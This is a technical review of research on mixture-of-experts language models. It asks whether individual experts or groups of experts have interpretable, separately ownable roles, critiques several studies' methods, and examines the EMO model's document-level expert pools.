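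In Wang and colleagues' full results, the committee's share of the weight exceeds half in 10 of the 26 layers they list for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 5 of the 48 in Qwen3 and none of the 16 in OLMoE. These results don't support their claim that the committees consistently capture the majority of the weight.

The overlap may come from where the researchers measured it. By default, they recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. If every prompt ends with the same request for an answer, that token is the same in chemistry and in law, so the router is likely to weight the experts similarly for both.

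The reported Gini coefficients, which measure inequality, strengthen this suspicion. The coefficient is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when one expert receives everything. A single token that divides its weight equally among eight of 128 experts has a coefficient of 1 − 8/128, or 0.94. Averaged over all nine domains, Qwen3's coefficient was 0.95, and the other two models' coefficients were also within about 0.02 of their single-token values. Thousands of varied tokens should have spread the weight across more experts and so produced lower coefficients.

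As a check, the researchers ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, which they sorted into four language groups. They again found small committees, but often with different members. The exam and web committees share no experts in six of the 14 layers that the researchers report for both kinds of text. Membership also depends on how many experts the analysis allows per token. When it allowed six instead of eight, only 39 per cent of OLMoE's original committee members remained, on average.

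Wang and colleagues also switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this cut the share of correct answers from 39 per cent to 12, 9 and 3 per cent, and raised the share of questions without an answer from 3 per cent to between 36 and 38. They acknowledge that they didn't compare this with switching off other experts. A loss of knowledge wouldn't explain scores this low, because guessing among four options would get 25 per cent right, and in the worst case only about 5 per cent of the answers given were right. The model may have lost the ability to answer in the expected form.

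Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to the same committee members across domains, while specialist terms went to many different experts. Wang and colleagues conclude that committees handle reasoning and grammar while other experts supply knowledge. The evidence is better for grammar than for reasoning, because an expert that receives the word "suppose" may not do any reasoning. Either way, a company could not give chemistry and law separate experts for the step at which these models answer an exam question.

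### Are an expert's neurons easier to understand?

Herbst and his co-authors reasoned that if most of an expert's neurons each represent one concept, and the router sends the expert only related tokens, a person should be able to understand the expert as a whole.

Their method, *k*-sparse probing, measures how many neurons it takes to recognise a concept. For each neuron j, they calculate

aⱼ = |average activation with the concept − average activation without it|.

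They keep the k neurons with the largest values and train a simple classifier on those alone. If k = 1 is enough, one neuron indicates the concept by itself. If the classifier needs 64, the concept is spread over many neurons. The 58 concepts included parts of speech, function calls in code, and fractions in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics.

The score for each classifier is its F1, which combines precision P (the share of its positive answers that are right) with recall R (the share of real cases it finds):

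F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Herbst and colleagues compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones. With a single neuron, the best expert often scored close to 1, while the best layer of a dense model scored much lower and only partly caught up as the number of neurons, k, increased. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, did worse than Qwen3, which runs a sixteenth. The researchers conclude that sparser routing makes neurons less polysemantic, as Chaudhari and colleagues' toy routing experiments had suggested.

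The comparison favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. For every concept, the researchers trained a probe on each layer of a dense model and on each expert of a mixture-of-experts model, then reported the best one. The last column below gives the number of probes from which the best was chosen, calculated from the sizes of the models.

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Competing probes per concept |
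|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | none | 32 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 256 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 6,144 |

The best of 6,144 probes will usually beat the best of 32, even if a typical probe is no better. A probe on a dense layer has more neurons to choose from than a probe on an expert, but each dense layer has only one probe. In this table, the models with sparser routing also have more probes, so the trend from Mixtral to Qwen3 could partly come from the number of probes.

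The selection of tokens creates a more serious bias. For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept. For each expert, they kept only the tokens that the router had sent to it, and they don't describe rebalancing them. A classifier that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share p of tokens with the concept, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.67 on balanced tokens, but 0.95 if the router sends an expert nine tokens with the concept for every one without, even though the classifier uses no information from any neuron. Searching for the best expert would tend to select experts that received mostly tokens with the concept.

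Filtering also leaves fewer tokens to test on. An expert that receives one token in eight gets about 625 of the 5,000, and a quarter of those, about 156, are for testing. Scores on so few tokens vary more by chance, which further inflates the best of a thousand scores.

Herbst and colleagues recognise that the router has already coarsely filtered the data, and say they want to measure what the expert represents within its own share. That is sensible for an owner, who only has to understand the tokens that the expert receives, but it is a poor basis for comparing the expert with a dense layer, which receives every token. A fairer test would divide each dense layer into 64 blocks of neurons, choose the best block, and score both models on equally balanced tokens. Without such a test, the claim that experts have much cleaner neurons is plausible but unproven.

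### A label for every expert

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. They ran 2 million tokens through three models and measured how much each expert added to the residual stream at each token,

gᵢ(x) × ‖Eᵢ(x)‖,

which is the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector. They gave a language model 20 of the passages in which an expert added most, along with the words its output made more likely, and asked for a one-sentence label. A second language model had to use the label to tell ten further passages of this kind from ten that belonged to other experts.

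Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another handles the endings of chemical names. An expert in Qwen3 responds to provinces, counties and districts in Iran. The researchers propose that experts specialise in narrow tasks, and that both sides of the older dispute were partly wrong. An expert may work only in LaTeX, but its task there is to close brackets, not to handle mathematics as a whole.

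To support this, they sorted all the words the model can produce into groups, varying the number of groups from 10 to 5,000, and measured how far each expert's favoured words departed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the departure was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. They take this as evidence that experts have narrow jobs, but finer groups almost guarantee a larger departure. An expert that promotes only words about bees will differ little from its layer's average if those words are grouped under "science", but a great deal if they are grouped under "insects".

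The researchers also wrote new sentences to fit the labels describing 30 OLMoE experts. In "the elephant in the room", for example, an expert might have to run on the second "the" and make "room" more likely as the next word. The expected expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the target word. Only eight of the 64 experts run at a time, so this mainly confirms that the router chose the expected one. That is still better than chance, since an arbitrary expert would run only one time in eight. As a control, the expert was also tested on sentences written for other experts, and it did not run 80 per cent of the time. This is less informative than it sounds, because a random expert would not run 87.5 per cent of the time.

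These labels describe each expert at its strongest. An average OLMoE expert runs on 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, but its label only has to fit the 40 passages where its effect is largest. Lasy and his co-authors also applied the same labelling method to ordinary passages, 15 per cent of which contained tokens routed to the expert being labelled. They used a stricter judge for this test, and the average F1 fell to 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b. A judge that always answered "yes" would score 0.26 on this test, compared with 0.67 on the balanced one. Almost a fifth of the OLMoE labels scored zero.

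One failure that Herbst and colleagues examined suggests why. They had labelled an OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.". The expert also completed the words "answers" and "jungle", and supplied the colon after the drive letter in file paths. An owner who relied on the label would miss about half of what the expert does, even in the passages that activate it most.

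### Several unrelated jobs in one expert

Lasy and colleagues think this is normal. A layer has perhaps 8 to 128 experts, and text contains far more than 128 kinds of thing, so each expert must deal with many. The domain specialisation hypothesis is that each expert takes a group of similar things, such as diseases, anatomy and surgery. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, an expert instead takes a collection of narrow things with little in common, much as a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated features.

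To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers identified which sparse-autoencoder latents cause the router to choose an expert. In gpt-oss-20b, four experts run on each token, so an expert runs if its score is higher than the fourth-highest score among the others. The difference between those two scores is the expert's margin. If an expert scores 2.0 and the fourth-highest score among the others is 1.7, its margin is 0.3. The researchers estimated how much the margin would fall without each latent. If the estimated fall is 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 margin, that latent is the reason the expert runs.

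They took the 20 latents that most distinctively favoured each expert, wrote a short description of each, and sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. Then they counted how many clusters an expert's 20 latents fell into. A pure specialist would occupy one. Random latents would occupy

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

on average, if the clusters are equally large. The results were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, each in the deepest layer tested.

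An expert's latents are thus more alike than random ones, but closer to random than to a single cluster. One cluster is a strict standard, because an expert for Java might reasonably need latents from clusters about import statements, databases and punctuation. Counting clusters also ignores how evenly the latents are spread among them. An expert with ten latents about Java and ten unrelated ones, each from a different cluster, occupies 11 clusters. So does an expert with two latents on each of nine subjects and one on each of two more. Only the first expert could have an owner with some idea of what it does.

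The method may add to the variety because it allows each latent on only one expert's list. If five experts all respond to the same code latents, four of them lose those latents and have to fill their 20 places with others. On the other hand, if the clusters are unequal in size, the random figure would be below 16.6, and the experts would look even closer to random.

In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, one expert responds to words for bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Lasy and colleagues produce such lists by showing a language model passages for 45 latents at a time. In their test on ordinary passages, the lists scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, well above the single-sentence labels. But with one version of the autoencoders, fewer than half of the passages that the judge matched to an expert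 contained its tokens.

### Why training might mix subjects

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. One, based on interference, extends the toy models of superposition from neurons to experts. Bruises and diodes seldom appear in the same passage, so one expert can store both and rarely has to process them together. Bruises and fractures often appear together, so they would interfere more if they shared an expert. On this view, training would tend to give each expert a mixture of subjects because doing so reduces interference.

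The other argument concerns load balancing. Left alone, a router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts, which then improve and attract still more tokens, while the rest learn little. Developers prevent this by adding a load-balancing loss to the training objective. A common form is

αN Σ fᵢpᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts in equal use, each f and p is 1/4, and the penalty is α × 4 × 4/16 = α. If everything goes to one expert, it is 4α.

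Training calculates this penalty on one batch of text at a time. Suppose a model has 32 experts and a small batch contains only legal documents. If the router sent them all to four legal experts, the other 28 would be idle and the penalty would be high. The router can reduce the penalty only by spreading legal text over all 32 experts, so after many such batches every expert has learned some law.

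The batches would have to be small for this to happen. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE's batches held 4 million tokens, enough for a thousand documents of 4,000 tokens each, which will usually cover many subjects. The argument may still apply if a training program balances small portions of a batch separately. OpenAI hasn't reported the batch size for gpt-oss.

No one in these studies trained a model with and without the penalty, so both explanations remain untested. Wang and colleagues make a different argument, that load balancing works against a natural tendency to centralise and so wastes computation, but they didn't train any models either. Their committees can exist despite the penalty, because it only requires balanced use across a whole batch. A few experts can receive most of the weight on the last token of a question while other experts are used more on other tokens.

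### Splitting a latent among the experts that produce it

The router's choice of an expert doesn't determine what the expert contributes. Zhuo and colleagues measured the contribution directly. They trained sparse autoencoders, with 1,048,576 latents each, on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. As in any mixture-of-experts layer, the output is y = Σ gⱼuⱼ, with gⱼ for the routing weight of expert j and uⱼ for its output. An active latent i is a weighted sum of the numbers in y, plus a constant:

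fᵢ = wᵢ · y + bᵢ.

Substituting the sum for y gives

fᵢ = Σ gⱼ(wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ.

Each term in the sum belongs to one expert, so the division is exact. Suppose three experts run, with routing weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the dot products of their outputs with the latent's direction are 4, 1 and −0.4. Their contributions are 1.2, 0.2 and −0.2, so the third expert slightly reduces the latent's activation even though it has the largest routing weight. Adding a constant of −0.1 gives an activation of 1.1.

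The researchers keep only the positive contributions, because a strongly negative one would leave the latent inactive and they would never see it. In the example, the shares are then 86 per cent (1.2/1.4) and 14 per cent. They then average each expert's share over all the tokens on which the latent is active, and say that an expert "dominates" the latent if its average share is at least 20 per cent.

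| Dominant experts per latent | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Exactly one | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| One or two | 89.9% | 85.1% | 92.7% |

A fifth of a latent's activation is a low threshold for calling an expert "dominant". A latent that gets 25 per cent of its activation from one expert and 5 per cent from each of 15 others counts as having exactly one dominant expert, even though the others together supply three-quarters of the activation.

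Zhuo and colleagues defend the threshold because it is far above 1/128, the share each expert would have if all contributed equally. But only eight experts run on a token, and in layer 30 the router gives the highest-ranked one an average weight of 23 per cent. Only 100 of the million latents are active at a time, so an average latent is active on about one token in 10,000, and many latents probably respond to a particular word in a particular context. The router may well send such a word to the same experts each time. Even if those experts contributed only in proportion to their weights, the top one would often pass the threshold.

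Individual tokens give better evidence of concentration. In layer 30, the expert that contributes most to an active latent supplies 51 per cent of the positive total on average, while the top routing weight is 23 per cent. Some of that difference would arise for any direction, because the largest of eight uneven numbers is always above their average. The researchers didn't repeat the calculation with random directions to measure how much. They also used only one dictionary size, and a smaller dictionary would have broader latents, which might well depend on more experts.

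Different experts dominate sets of latents that hardly overlap. In layer 30, 40.5 per cent of pairs of experts share none, and the highest Jaccard overlap is 0.098. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because sets this small would hardly overlap even if they were chosen at random. An average expert dominates 9,170 latents out of more than a million, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of only 0.004. The same problem applies to the separate lists of subject neurons that Armstrong and colleagues found.

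Knowing what the sets contain is more useful to an owner. The researchers sampled up to 2,000 latents from each expert's set in layer 30, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 describe each latent, and counted how many descriptions fitted a theme.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its latents | Share in other experts' sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
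| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Each of these four experts has a specialty that a person could describe, and it is narrower than "code" or "mathematics". But they are the paper's chosen examples, and the full list of 128 labels is more mixed. Expert 72 is labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". Other labels combine string manipulation with recipes, Python programming contests with Star Wars, and Christian theology with the rules of role-playing games. By a rough count, more than a dozen labels join unrelated themes. The number of experts that mix unrelated themes is probably higher, because GPT-5.5 had only nine words for each label and was told to drop the lighter themes if they didn't fit.

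GPT-5.5 then grouped the labels into 11 domains. Computing has 28 experts, mathematics and reasoning has 20, and text form, which covers punctuation, delimiters and page formatting, has 21. Some experts in this one layer deal mostly with subjects and others mostly with the surface of the text, so both sides of the older dispute could find support in it. Computing may have so many experts because Qwen3 saw a lot of code in training, but Alibaba hasn't published the training data mix, and Zhuo and colleagues call this explanation a conjecture. The number may also reflect the text they used to train the autoencoder, a quarter of which was worked reasoning.

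### How far the results agree

A feature can depend mainly on one or two experts even if every subject uses the same experts. A chemistry question and a law question both contain question marks, numbered options and a request for an answer. If one expert supplies most of the latents for question marks and another supplies most of those for numbered options, both experts will run on both questions. Most of the apparent conflict between Wang and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues disappears because each exam subject combines many features, and the last token of a question probably carries few of the features that distinguish one subject from another.

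Both papers studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, so their lists can also be compared expert by expert. Wang and colleagues give experts 40, 65 and 116 as the committee for layer 30. Zhuo and colleagues label expert 40 as competitive programming, expert 65 as biblical references, fiction franchises and coordinates in image files, and expert 116 as online shop listings. The papers may number the layers differently, but the match is only a little better for the layer 31 committee, which consists of experts 24 (formatting and delimiters), 57 (front-end web development) and 92 (medical anatomy).

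None of the subject labels explains why these experts would receive so much weight on exam questions of every kind. A label can therefore describe most of an expert's latents correctly and still omit some of what the expert does most regularly. This could easily happen because the labels count every latent equally, whether it is active once in a thousand tokens or once in a million. Expert 57, for example, could have hundreds of rare latents for web frameworks and a few common ones for something else.

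The same comparison favours the superposed specialisation hypothesis, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between Lasy and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues. In Qwen3, one expert dominates many latents for import statements, Android code and Java database calls, whereas these should be scattered over many experts if training keeps features that occur together in separate experts. In 19 of the 20 pairs of experts with the most latents in common, both experts belong to the same domain, compared with about 13 per cent of all pairs.

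Their methods differ in several ways that could produce opposite impressions.

| | Lasy and colleagues | Zhuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Experts per layer | 32 and 64 | 128 |
| What they measure | What makes the router select an expert | What the expert adds to the output |
| Latents in each dictionary | 131,072 and 32,768 | 1,048,576 |
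| Latents examined per expert | 20 | Up to 2,000 |
| Test of coherence | Number of clusters among about 50 | Share of latents that fit one theme |

The number of experts is one likely reason for the conflict, since a layer with 128 has more room for a Java specialist than a layer with 32. The difference between which tokens an expert receives and what it does with them may matter more. A router could send an expert many kinds of token, and the expert could still have a large effect on only a few of them. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about the toy routing experiments, where an expert's contents could be orderly even if the routing to it was not. Running both methods on the same layer of the same model would show how much of the conflict is real. For now, the evidence from Qwen3 suggests that experts have recognisable jobs, though the evidence from the other two models suggests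 that an expert has more than one.

### Could a team own an expert?

An expert in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model has the clearest boundary of any part so far, because two engineers would always agree on exactly which weights belong to it. It is not yet an ownable part, because they would agree less easily on which expert to give to whom. A software department that asked for the computing experts would receive 28 of the 128 in layer 30, including the one that also covers recipes, and would need a new selection for each of the other 47 layers.

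Each expert has a wide interface with the rest of the model. In Qwen3, an expert takes all 2,048 numbers of the residual stream as input and adds its result back to the same stream. Whether it runs depends on how its score compares with those of the 127 other experts. If the owner of expert 69 retrained its part of the router to send it more JavaScript, expert 57 might stop running on some of the web pages it used to handle, even though nobody had changed expert 57.

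No study here has properly tested whether an expert can change separately. A proper test would remove or retrain one expert, measure the effect on many kinds of text, and compare it with the effect of doing the same to a random expert. Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize that editing an expert would mainly affect the latents it dominates, but they didn't edit any. Lasy and colleagues cite work by Fayyaz and colleagues in which switching off a small set of experts reliably changed whether a model refused unsafe requests. Lasy and colleagues point out that this shows only that those experts take part in refusals, not that they do nothing else.

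Expert 50, the Java specialist, is the best candidate for separate ownership. A short description of its job fits nearly nine tenths of the latents it dominates. But seven other experts run on the same tokens, and on average even the largest contributor to a latent supplies only about half of the total positive contribution. If a team corrected a mistake about Java in expert 50, the other experts might still produce it. With expert 72, the problem is that a repair to its handling of binary search could also affect an unrelated topic, such as the model's advice on muscle exercises.

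## EMO, a model trained so that groups of experts work alone

Seven other experts run alongside expert 50 on every Java token, so a team might do better to own a whole group of experts. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested six groups in an ordinary model that runs 8 of 128 experts on each token. Each group was supposed to handle one language or one ability, such as mathematics or code. The researchers preregistered their test, then switched off each group and checked whether performance declined in that group's area but held up in the others. Only the Arabic group passed reliably. For the other five, the result depended on the choice of texts, measure and statistical threshold. Armstrong and colleagues also found the cleanest separation in a language when they studied dense models.

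Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, instead trained a model so that usable groups of experts would form. They relied on the fact that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, rather than assigning subjects to experts in advance, as FlexOlmo's developers did.

### One pool of experts for each document

An ordinary router chooses experts for each token separately. EMO's training adds a restriction:

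1. For every token t in a document, the router gives each expert i a probability pₜ(i).
2. The layer averages these probabilities over all T tokens, p̄(i) = (1/T) Σ pₜ(i).
3. The d experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
4. Each token runs the k experts in the pool that score highest for it. Their weights are their original probabilities divided by the pool's total for that token.

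Ai2's *EMO* (2026), the announcement from the research institute that released the model, illustrates the rule with 10 experts, a pool of 4 and 2 active per token. Suppose a medical document has only three tokens, and the router gives these probabilities, in per cent:

| Expert | "patient" | "the" | "dose" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 36 | 22 |
| 7 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
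| 9 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| The other five together | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |

The pool is experts 2, 4, 7 and 9. "Patient" and "dose" use experts 2 and 4, as they would in an ordinary model. "The" would ordinarily use experts 5 and 9, and expert 5 might come to specialise in articles. Because expert 5 is outside the pool, "the" uses experts 9 and 7 instead. The pool's total for "the" is 55 per cent, so expert 9 gets a weight of 20/55, or 0.36, and expert 7 gets 15/55, or 0.27. Experts 7 and 9 therefore learn to handle "the" in medical text, while a different pool would learn to handle it in a document about football.

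EMO has 128 experts in each layer. One shared expert runs on every token, and the router chooses among the other 127. If a document's pool held only eight experts, the number each token needs, all its tokens would use the same ones, and if it held all 127, EMO would be an ordinary model. The researchers picked a random pool size between these limits for each document, because a model trained with a fixed size came to depend on it. A version trained only with pools of 32 scored 36.6 per cent on MMLU when it had 32 experts to choose from, but only 33.6 with all 128. With random sizes, the scores were 37.0 and 38.1.

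### Why the balancing has to cover many documents

The pool rule restricts each document to a few experts, while the load-balancing loss penalises uneven use of the experts. Whether the two conflict depends on how many documents the loss covers at a time. In the example with 10 experts, suppose each document divides its tokens and routing probability equally among the four experts in its pool. If the loss covers one document, f and p are 1/4 for those four experts and zero for the rest, so the penalty is α × 10 × 4 × 1/16 = 2.5α. As with the small batch of legal documents, the router can reach the minimum, α, only by spreading the text evenly over all 10 experts.

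Now suppose the loss is computed over five documents whose pools together include every expert twice. Each expert handles a tenth of the tokens, so the penalty is α × 10 × 10 × 1/100 = α, even though every document still uses only four experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min found that training was unstable when they balanced over a few documents, and much steadier when they combined the counts from many.

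This bears on the suggestion by Lasy and colleagues that balancing over small batches scatters subjects among experts. Qwen3 fits this suggestion, since it was balanced over many documents and its experts had the more recognisable roles in the earlier studies. But the ordinary model that Wang, Bhagia and Min trained for comparison was apparently also balanced over many documents, and its routing still mostly followed word types. Such balancing may allow experts to group by subject without being enough to make them do so.

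### The cost to the whole model

EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active on each token. The researchers trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. They trained an ordinary model with the same architecture on the same data. They also did shorter training runs on 130 billion tokens. The table gives the scores of the whole models, in per cent. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

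| Model | Training tokens | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five generative tasks | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 5 trillion | 63.5 | 57.6 | 42.8 | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary MoE | 1 trillion | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 1 trillion | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| Dense | 130 billion | 54.1 | 41.5 | 33.0 | 12.2 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary MoE | 130 billion | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
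| EMO | 130 billion | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |

EMO is better than the ordinary model on MMLU and worse in the other four columns, so the paper's conclusion that the two match is slightly generous. The pattern is the same at both lengths of training, so it is probably not chance. The losses are below 2 points, but on GSM8K that means solving about a seventh fewer problems. Still, this is a small sacrifice if the groups work as intended. All these models are weak by current standards, and nobody knows whether the losses would stay small in a much larger model.

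### Keeping only the experts for one subject

To build a group for a subject, the researchers ran sample questions through the model, averaged the router's probabilities and kept the highest-ranked experts in each layer. They threw the rest away and tested what remained on other questions in the same subject. For MMLU and MMLU-Pro, they did this separately for each of 16 and 13 subject categories and averaged the results. Wang, Bhagia and Min report these scores without further training:

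| Experts kept | MMLU, EMO | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU-Pro, EMO | MMLU-Pro, ordinary | GSM8K, EMO | GSM8K, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 42.4 | 18.5 | 19.3 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 39.4 | 18.2 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 4.9 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 30.8 | 17.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 24.6 | 16.6 | 9.5 | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 22.7 | 14.7 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |

The paper summarises the loss as about 1 point for EMO with a quarter of its experts (32) and 3 points with an eighth (16), against about 10 and 15 points for the ordinary model. These losses look small partly because guessing already scores 25 per cent on MMLU. With 32 experts, EMO loses about 8 per cent of its score above guessing, and the ordinary model loses two thirds. With 16 experts, EMO loses 16 per cent and the ordinary model loses all of it.

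EMO's performance depends on which experts are kept. When the researchers kept experts at random, its scores fell quickly towards guessing as the groups shrank. They ran this test because EMO, unlike the ordinary model, was trained with restricted pools throughout, which might have given it an unfair advantage by teaching it to work without some experts, whichever ones they were. A more elaborate selection method, Easy-EP, helped the ordinary model when it kept many experts, but didn't prevent the collapse in small groups.

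The averages leave out MMLU's catch-all category, "other". In the shorter-trained version of EMO, keeping 32 experts lowered the score on this category from 52.2 to 39.8. The researchers reasonably take this as further evidence that abilities are localised, since a mixture of subjects should need more than one group of experts.

A company that needs only one subject could also train a small model from scratch. The researchers compared the two options using models trained on 130 billion tokens. In the table, the two models in each pair take up about the same amount of memory.

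| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | GSM8K after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMO, 32 experts kept | 37.0 | 15.2 | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| Ordinary MoE built with 32 experts | 35.9 | 13.5 | 3.4 | 15.5 |
| EMO, 8 experts kept | 33.7 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 13.3 |
| Dense model | 33.0 | 12.2 | 2.7 | 7.6 |

EMO's groups beat the small models in every comparison except one, the fine-tuned 32-expert model on GSM8K. The paper's claim to "match or outperform" omits this exception. Most of the margins are small. The small models also had to cover every subject, while the researchers picked a new group from EMO for each subject, so a small model trained mainly on one subject would be harder to beat.

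The most useful result for anyone who already has an ordinary model is in an appendix. The researchers applied the pool rule to an ordinary model only in the final 50 billion of its 1 trillion training tokens. With 32 experts kept, it scored 38.8 on MMLU, compared with 30.8 for the ordinary model and 41.4 for EMO. Using the rule for about 5 per cent of training therefore produced three quarters of EMO's gain over the ordinary model, and the full model lost almost nothing on MMLU. The paper understates this result when it says only that the model "exhibits signs of modularity".

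All of these results come from EMO's own developers. They have released the model, the ordinary baseline and the training code, so other groups can check the results.

### How much the groups overlap

To see what the experts had specialised in, the researchers took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and grouped the tokens into 32 clusters by how the router assigned them to experts. Typical clusters in the ordinary model were prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's included health, US politics, and reviews of films and books. Nearly all the tokens in an article about abdominal exercises fell into EMO's health cluster.

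The training rule partly explains this, because it makes the tokens of one document share experts. But it doesn't require two documents about health to share experts, so the fact that they do is more interesting. Some of EMO's clusters, such as the one for sentence and paragraph endings, are unrelated to subject. The owner of the health experts would presumably want some of the experts used for those clusters too.

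The paper measures overlap between topics with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two topics use every expert in the same proportions and 0 if they have no experts in common. Across 24 topics in a sample of 20 million web documents, most pairs scored above 0.6 in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in the later layers. Early layers showed little division by topic in either model.

Two topics with a similarity of 0.4 can still share many experts. Suppose each topic uses 32 of the 127 routed experts, all equally. Their cosine similarity is the number of shared experts divided by 32, so 0.4 means about 13 shared experts and a Jaccard overlap of 0.25. Two random groups would share about eight, giving a similarity of 0.25 and a Jaccard overlap of 0.14. Topics don't actually use their experts equally, so this is only a rough guide, but the paper doesn't report how many experts the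 groups for, say, biology and health share.

The groups must share many experts. If each of the 16 MMLU categories keeps 32 experts in a layer, at most 128 experts fill 512 places, so an average expert belongs to about four groups. Sixteen owners with no experts in common could have only about eight each. With eight experts, EMO's average on MMLU falls to 36.1, losing more than a third of its score above guessing. Those eight-expert groups were free to overlap, so separate groups would probably do worse.

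Which experts belong to a group also depends on who selects them, because an owner has to choose how many experts to keep and which sample questions to use. One sample prompt with a few worked examples was enough to find a good group, and on GSM8K smaller samples gave better groups than larger ones. The researchers suggest that averaging over many questions makes the selection less precise. Two engineers who used different samples could therefore select different experts for "mathematics".

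### What every group still shares

EMO divides only the feed-forward blocks. All the groups share the same attention layers and read from and write to the same residual stream. If a biology team changed how attention handles long chemical names, it would change this for the law team too.

The shared expert is another part held in common, and changing such a part is risky. In *SEUF* (2024), a study of how to make ordinary mixture-of-experts models forget chosen information, altering one relevant expert together with four shared experts harmed the models' general ability more than altering the six most relevant experts in a layer.

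EMO might not need its shared expert. In a test with pools fixed at 32, the version without a shared expert scored 37.2 on MMLU with 32 experts kept, slightly higher than the 36.6 scored by the version with one. The whole model scored lower without the shared expert, at 31.9 against 33.6. The developers kept it because they judged that it improved performance, but a company that cared more about clean boundaries between groups of experts might accept the lower score.

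### Putting a changed group back

Keeping one group of experts and discarding the rest shows that the group is enough for its subject. An owner who wants to repair or remove the group also needs to know how changing only that group affects the other subjects.

The researchers report one experiment of this kind, which they call preliminary. They fine-tuned a group of 32 experts on its own, then put it back into the full model in place of the original 32. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the fine-tuned group alone, perhaps because the group had learned to work without the other 96 experts, which were now competing for the same tokens again.

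This is encouraging because it shows that a team could work on part of the model and return it in a usable state. But the paper gives no scores for the experiment and doesn't report its effect on other subjects. If the average expert serves four categories, a biology team's improvement might well alter the answers on health. Ai2 lists how to update modules without disrupting the full model as an open question. Retraining each group in turn and measuring every subject after each retraining would do much to answer this, by producing a damage matrix like the one Armstrong and colleagues made.

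Wang, Bhagia and Min also propose switching off groups of experts. A service for children could run without the experts for gambling and adult content, for example, and a developer could restrict access to biomedical knowledge. They haven't tested this either. The good results with small groups give some reason for caution, because a model that keeps an ability with only 16 experts might also keep it after those 16 are removed, by using other experts.

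### Designs for removing and adding experts

Another design is meant mainly to make a model's workings easier to understand, but its developers also used it to remove knowledge. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, argue that ordinary experts mix unrelated subjects because there are too few of them, and they give each layer 262,144. That many separate networks would take too much memory, so they build each expert from two halves. In one version, expert (i, j) computes

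Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ,

where σ is a simple function like ReLU. There are 512 choices for the first half (Uᵢ and bᵢ) and 512 for the second (Vⱼ and cⱼ), and 512 × 512 = 262,144. The experts can be very narrow. One of those the paper describes responds to chemical formulas such as SO₂.

Park and colleagues report that they can remove a subject, a language or toxic content by manipulating experts, without degrading general performance. Even before any removal, their models perform slightly worse than dense models. The better version of their largest model, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 51.1 per cent on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0 for a dense model of similar size.

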